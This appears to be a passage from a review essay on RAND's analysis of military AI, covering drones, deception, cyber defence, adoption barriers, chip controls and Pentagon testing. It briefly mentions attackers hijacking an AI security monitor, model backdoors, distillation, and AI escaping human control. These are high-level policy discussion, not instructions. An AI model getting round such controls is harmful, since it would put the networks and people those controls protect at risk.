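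The test supports RAND's premise that machines can do much of a staff's thinking. But the planners received their information ready-made, so the test could not show whether headquarters or local commanders should make decisions. Richards and Arrington think both could benefit, because smaller staffs are easier to disperse and give off fewer signals for an enemy to find. They also warn that a staff with few people to spare may not survive the loss of a network link or a section chief.

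### Attacking and defending networks

RAND's researchers are more hopeful about cyber defence. Attackers have the advantage today because they need only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect all of it. According to ScienceBlog, the researchers think AI could begin to reverse this by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws.

If a program has V flaws and an attacker has a chance p of finding each one in a year, the chance of finding at least one that year is 1 − (1 − p)^V.

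| Situation | Flaws | Chance of finding each | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | 1% | 87% |
| AI removes nine flaws in ten before release | 20 | 1% | 18% |
| Attackers also become ten times better at searching | 20 | 10% | 88% |
| Old software, better attackers | 200 | 10% | Almost 100% |

Better code helps defenders a great deal if attackers don't get better at finding flaws, but equally large improvements in finding them cancel the benefit. Old software is most at risk because attackers can use AI on it immediately, while replacing it takes years. Attackers could easily gain from AI before defenders do, and armed forces that keep aircraft and ships for decades would be especially exposed.

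Each repair is also more useful when there are fewer flaws. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw at random, the chance that they find the same one is one divided by the number of flaws. The defender's repair therefore stops the attacker 0.5 percent of the time when there are 200 flaws and 5 percent of the time when there are 20. A defender who uses AI to find and fix half of all the flaws would stop half of such attacks.

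The progress in coding that METR measures does not show whether attackers or defenders will gain more, because a model that is good at writing code may also be good at finding flaws in it. RAND's forecast depends on developers being able to search a program for flaws before they release it, while attackers usually have to wait until it is in use.

Using AI to defend a network also gives attackers a new target. ScienceBlog notes that an intruder who takes over an AI security monitor could gain access to the entire network it protects. The PLA's plans to corrupt an enemy's data and algorithms suggest that a military network would face such attempts from the start of a war.

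## What RAND recommends, who could carry it out and how the work was received

Burdette and colleagues conclude that the American military should use AI to exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience, which is a network's ability to keep working under attack. According to ScienceBlog, this would require the Pentagon to accept losing some of its drones, resist fitting every robotic aircraft with the best equipment, and invest seriously in deception instead of treating it as an afterthought.

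The warning about equipment matters because, under the square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If new equipment raises the price of a simple aircraft by 6 percent, the same budget buys fewer aircraft, and each must be about 12 percent more effective to keep the force equally strong. Deception needs similar discipline. For example, an army could buy decoys with each missile launcher and test both against the sensors an enemy is likely to use.

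Because RAND assumes that both sides have advanced AI and adapt to each other, planners who accept its argument should not count on a lasting lead. Steckler describes how the Switchblade, an American attack drone, performed poorly against an adaptive enemy in Ukraine because its early tests had not prepared it for heavy jamming. A growing number of drones there now avoid jamming because their pilots steer them through fibre-optic cables. Target-recognition software and the decoys meant to fool it would need the same constant revision.

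The hardest advice to follow is to reorganise the force around AI rather than add AI to existing units. Steckler offers Apache attack helicopters as a cautionary example. In 2006 an American aviation brigade in Iraq paired them with drones, and its commander says the share of successful missions rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried pairing Apaches with a drone called the Shadow, but used the drone mainly to help the helicopter pilot see more. Some units stopped taking their Shadows to war. The Army still named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and kept the programme until 2025.

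RAND's advice would also affect the rest of the defence budget. China can buy cheap drones too, so American bases would need interceptors cheap enough to use against them. Thousands of extra aircraft, even unpiloted ones, would need storage, transport and spare parts. If better code is the best hope for cyber defence, the military has to replace its old software as well as write new programs carefully.

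### Whether the United States is good at adopting AI

According to ScienceBlog, RAND's researchers think the advantage might go to the side that manages the transition best, rather than the one with the cleverest algorithm. ScienceBlog adds that this side is far from guaranteed to be the United States. A separate RAND paper, *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, likewise argues that Americans are preparing for a short race to AGI when the real race is a long one to spread AI widely. Political scientists had already made similar arguments about technology in general. Horowitz argues that how quickly a military adopts a technology depends on its ability to change as well as its money, and Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain a military advantage by spreading a technology, not merely by inventing it.

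Steckler's study is a good test of how well the United States adopts new technology. It draws on Steckler's experience as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, the defence industry and universities. The eight barriers to adoption are technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial weakness, testing requirements, difficulty integrating new systems and oversight.

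Several of these barriers slowed Replicator, a programme the Biden administration launched in 2023 to deliver thousands of expendable autonomous drones within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was largely to blame. The programme had no budget of its own, so it relied on the armed services for money and contracts, and a committee from the services chose the aircraft.

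The United States can also move quickly. In summer 2025 SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that it reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later. It is unclear whether such a small company could produce the drone in very large numbers.

The American position looks weakest in production. Chinese companies supply more than 80 percent of the world's commercial drones, and one manufacturer told CNN that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because of limits on Chinese components. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns.

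Steckler expects a total war with China to weaken most of the barriers. Politicians would pay for more research, officials would shorten their reviews, and officers at every level would be more willing to adopt whatever worked. But a war would not quickly produce new factories, replacements for Chinese parts or drones that see well through smoke, and integrating many new systems would remain difficult. A force that relies on mass needs these things. If the United States waits for a war before it changes, it may want to build a large robotic force but be unable to do so in time.

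Interviews and case histories are good evidence of why programmes fail, but they cannot show how often this happens. A study of American barriers also cannot show that China does better.

### China's own difficulties

Chinese officers have some of the same complaints. Wang and colleagues found that, besides the shortage of data and expertise, officers worry about backdoors, which are hidden ways into software, and "information cocoons", in which people see only what fits their existing views. American forces have data problems too. In 2024 the manager of a US Army AI project said the Army's data were scattered and unlabelled, and Steckler reports that the Navy keeps only a tiny share of the data its warships produce.

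Wang and colleagues think the PLA might use more advanced AI to make up for its commanders' shortcomings. This could work against mission command if officers came to depend on software that headquarters controls, or support it if the software made junior officers good enough for their superiors to trust.

The articles contained little discussion of escalation or of AI escaping human control, both common worries in Western writing. An army that worries less about these risks may adopt AI faster but discover the dangers later. Public journals are an imperfect guide to how much Chinese officers worry, because they may discuss such risks in private.

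China's leaders seem to value AI adoption. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use rather than reach AGI. That aim suits a long competition over adoption, and China has the factories for a strategy that relies on large numbers of weapons. There is much less evidence that Chinese officers would use those weapons well, because the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. RAND's doubts about an American advantage in adoption are reasonable, but the evidence for a Chinese advantage is mostly about manufacturing.

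### What the war with Iran showed

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 showed how much AI can speed up one part of a war. An American intelligence official whom Steckler cites said that computer vision, software that interprets images, had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude to the Maven targeting system raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If the official's figure is right, the system could process targets nearly 15 times as fast as they were being struck. More analysis would then add little, because the supply of aircraft, weapons and worthwhile targets would limit the number of strikes, which fits RAND's view of what happens when thinking is no longer the bottleneck.

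Steckler concludes that AI made the strikes faster and more numerous without bringing strategic success or changing how America fights. Arquilla's criticism of air power supports a similar conclusion. Faster analysis also cannot make up for old information. Kane and Chaudhry mention an American strike on an Iranian school that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. The evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a specific error by AI.

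Scharre (2026), a defence analyst, concludes more broadly from the war that cheap drones and AI are helping weaker states and armed groups to compete with the United States, which will not have the kind of lead in these technologies that it once had in stealth and precision weapons. The American military copied LUCAS, for example, from a much poorer opponent. But the war with Iran tested AI mainly as an aid to American targeting, so it is weak evidence about a contest with China, in which both sides would have advanced AI.

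### How long an American lead could last

RAND's advice would be less persuasive if the United States could stay far ahead in AI, and the best reason to think it could is computing power. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) describes how the US government began banning exports of high-end chips in 2022. By June 2026 Congress was also advancing a bill to restrict rivals' ability to make such chips. The aim is to deny rivals the hardware they need to build AI at scale.

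Armed forces need computing power to use AI as well as to train it. A headquarters running thousands of AI agents at once to study images, plan attacks and defend networks needs enough chips for all of them. This could give the United States an advantage even if China had equally good models. However, a drone that steers itself through its last kilometre needs a small onboard chip rather than a data centre. Steckler notes that the United States and its allies dominate the market for advanced drone chips, but that Russia has obtained some through grey-market suppliers.

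Elbaum argues that limits on chip exports cannot preserve the lead because of distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a better one. The imitator only needs to collect the better model's answers, not steal the model itself. On Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the answers they prefer, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in 2026, according to figures Elbaum cites from Stanford's *AI Index*.

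The Arena figures show that Chinese models are close in everyday use, but people's preferences may hide larger differences on hard tasks. In Elbaum's example of cheap distillation, the roughly $600 spent covered only the last step of building the model. Stanford researchers in 2023 started with Meta's Llama, which had cost $82,000 to train, and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model to produce one that followed instructions well. Distillation lets a follower catch up more cheaply, but the follower still needs a capable model to start from and chips to run the result.

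Elbaum suggests placing Pentagon liaisons inside AI companies and giving the military exclusive use of powerful new models for a period before their public release. This head start would help only if the military could put the models into service before the public release. Kane and Chaudhry report that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. An American lead in models could therefore disappear during certification.

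### The Pentagon's plan and the problem of testing

The Pentagon published its own AI strategy in January 2026, the same month as RAND's report, and there is no sign that either influenced the other. The memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the defence department, aims to accelerate America's "Military AI Dominance". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes a plan built around seven "pace-setting projects", wider access to data and more computing power. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* highlights projects on AI-powered swarms, battle-management agents and turning intelligence into weapons faster.

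Swarms fit RAND's advice on mass. The memorandum also calls for "re-imagining" how the military works instead of adding AI to existing routines, which is close to RAND's advice on the transition. But none of the projects the department highlighted is about deception. The Pentagon also wants to win by adopting better AI faster than its rivals, whereas RAND's researchers ask what would still work if the rivals had it too.

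Speed is central to the Pentagon's plan. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's paper for military programme managers, describes a "30-day AI Model Parity requirement", under which the department must adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), project leaders must also demonstrate progress every month, starting in July 2026. In August, Kane and Chaudhry reported that the department had missed the July deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.

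Kane and Chaudhry support removing many of the old rules, but warn that the Pentagon has weakened its ability to check what it buys. In May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the main operational testing office by about half, and the office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes. In 2024 tests, the latest with public results, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven has changed a great deal since then and may now do better than the analysts, but nobody outside the programme can tell.

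Human review may not catch the errors either. If officers spent 20 minutes checking each of 5,000 targets a day, the work would take more than 200 people on eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per target, four people could do it, but they would have little chance of noticing a mistake. Kane and Chaudhry recall that in 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, operating largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries' crews had learned to trust the system and had no way to question its sensor data.

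Deception matters for RAND's advice because it makes testing harder. If the Pentagon does not know how often its software misidentifies ordinary vehicles, it cannot know how the software would cope with enemy decoys. Testing could even speed up adoption, since officers are more likely to use a system they have good reason to trust.

Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent testing centres that compare each new model with human analysts and try to trick it. They also want faster security certification, kept separate from tests of whether a model works. Steckler also wants to modernise testing and oversight rather than remove them. He suggests testing cheap drones in the field while giving advanced fighters years of evaluation. Congress has already authorised a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI and a committee to oversee it, but by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the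 deadlines for all three.

### A thin reception

RAND's work on the four contests has attracted little public discussion. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's security studies programme announced the 2026 report on its website because Burdette is a former student. A Danish website includes the report in a reading list, with only the authors' names, a short abstract and a link. ScienceBlog's article is much more detailed, but it is enthusiastic about the findings and doesn't test them. Neither the report nor the 2025 working paper seems to have received a detailed rebuttal, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon has used either.

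Steckler, Scharre, and Kane and Chaudhry address some of the same questions as RAND, but not in response to its paper. Where they agree with RAND, on cheap drones and the importance of adoption, their support is useful because they draw on other evidence, much of it from Ukraine and Iran. RAND's more unusual claims have had less outside scrutiny. Corn discusses fog of war machines, but mainly considers the legal problem they pose rather than whether they would work.
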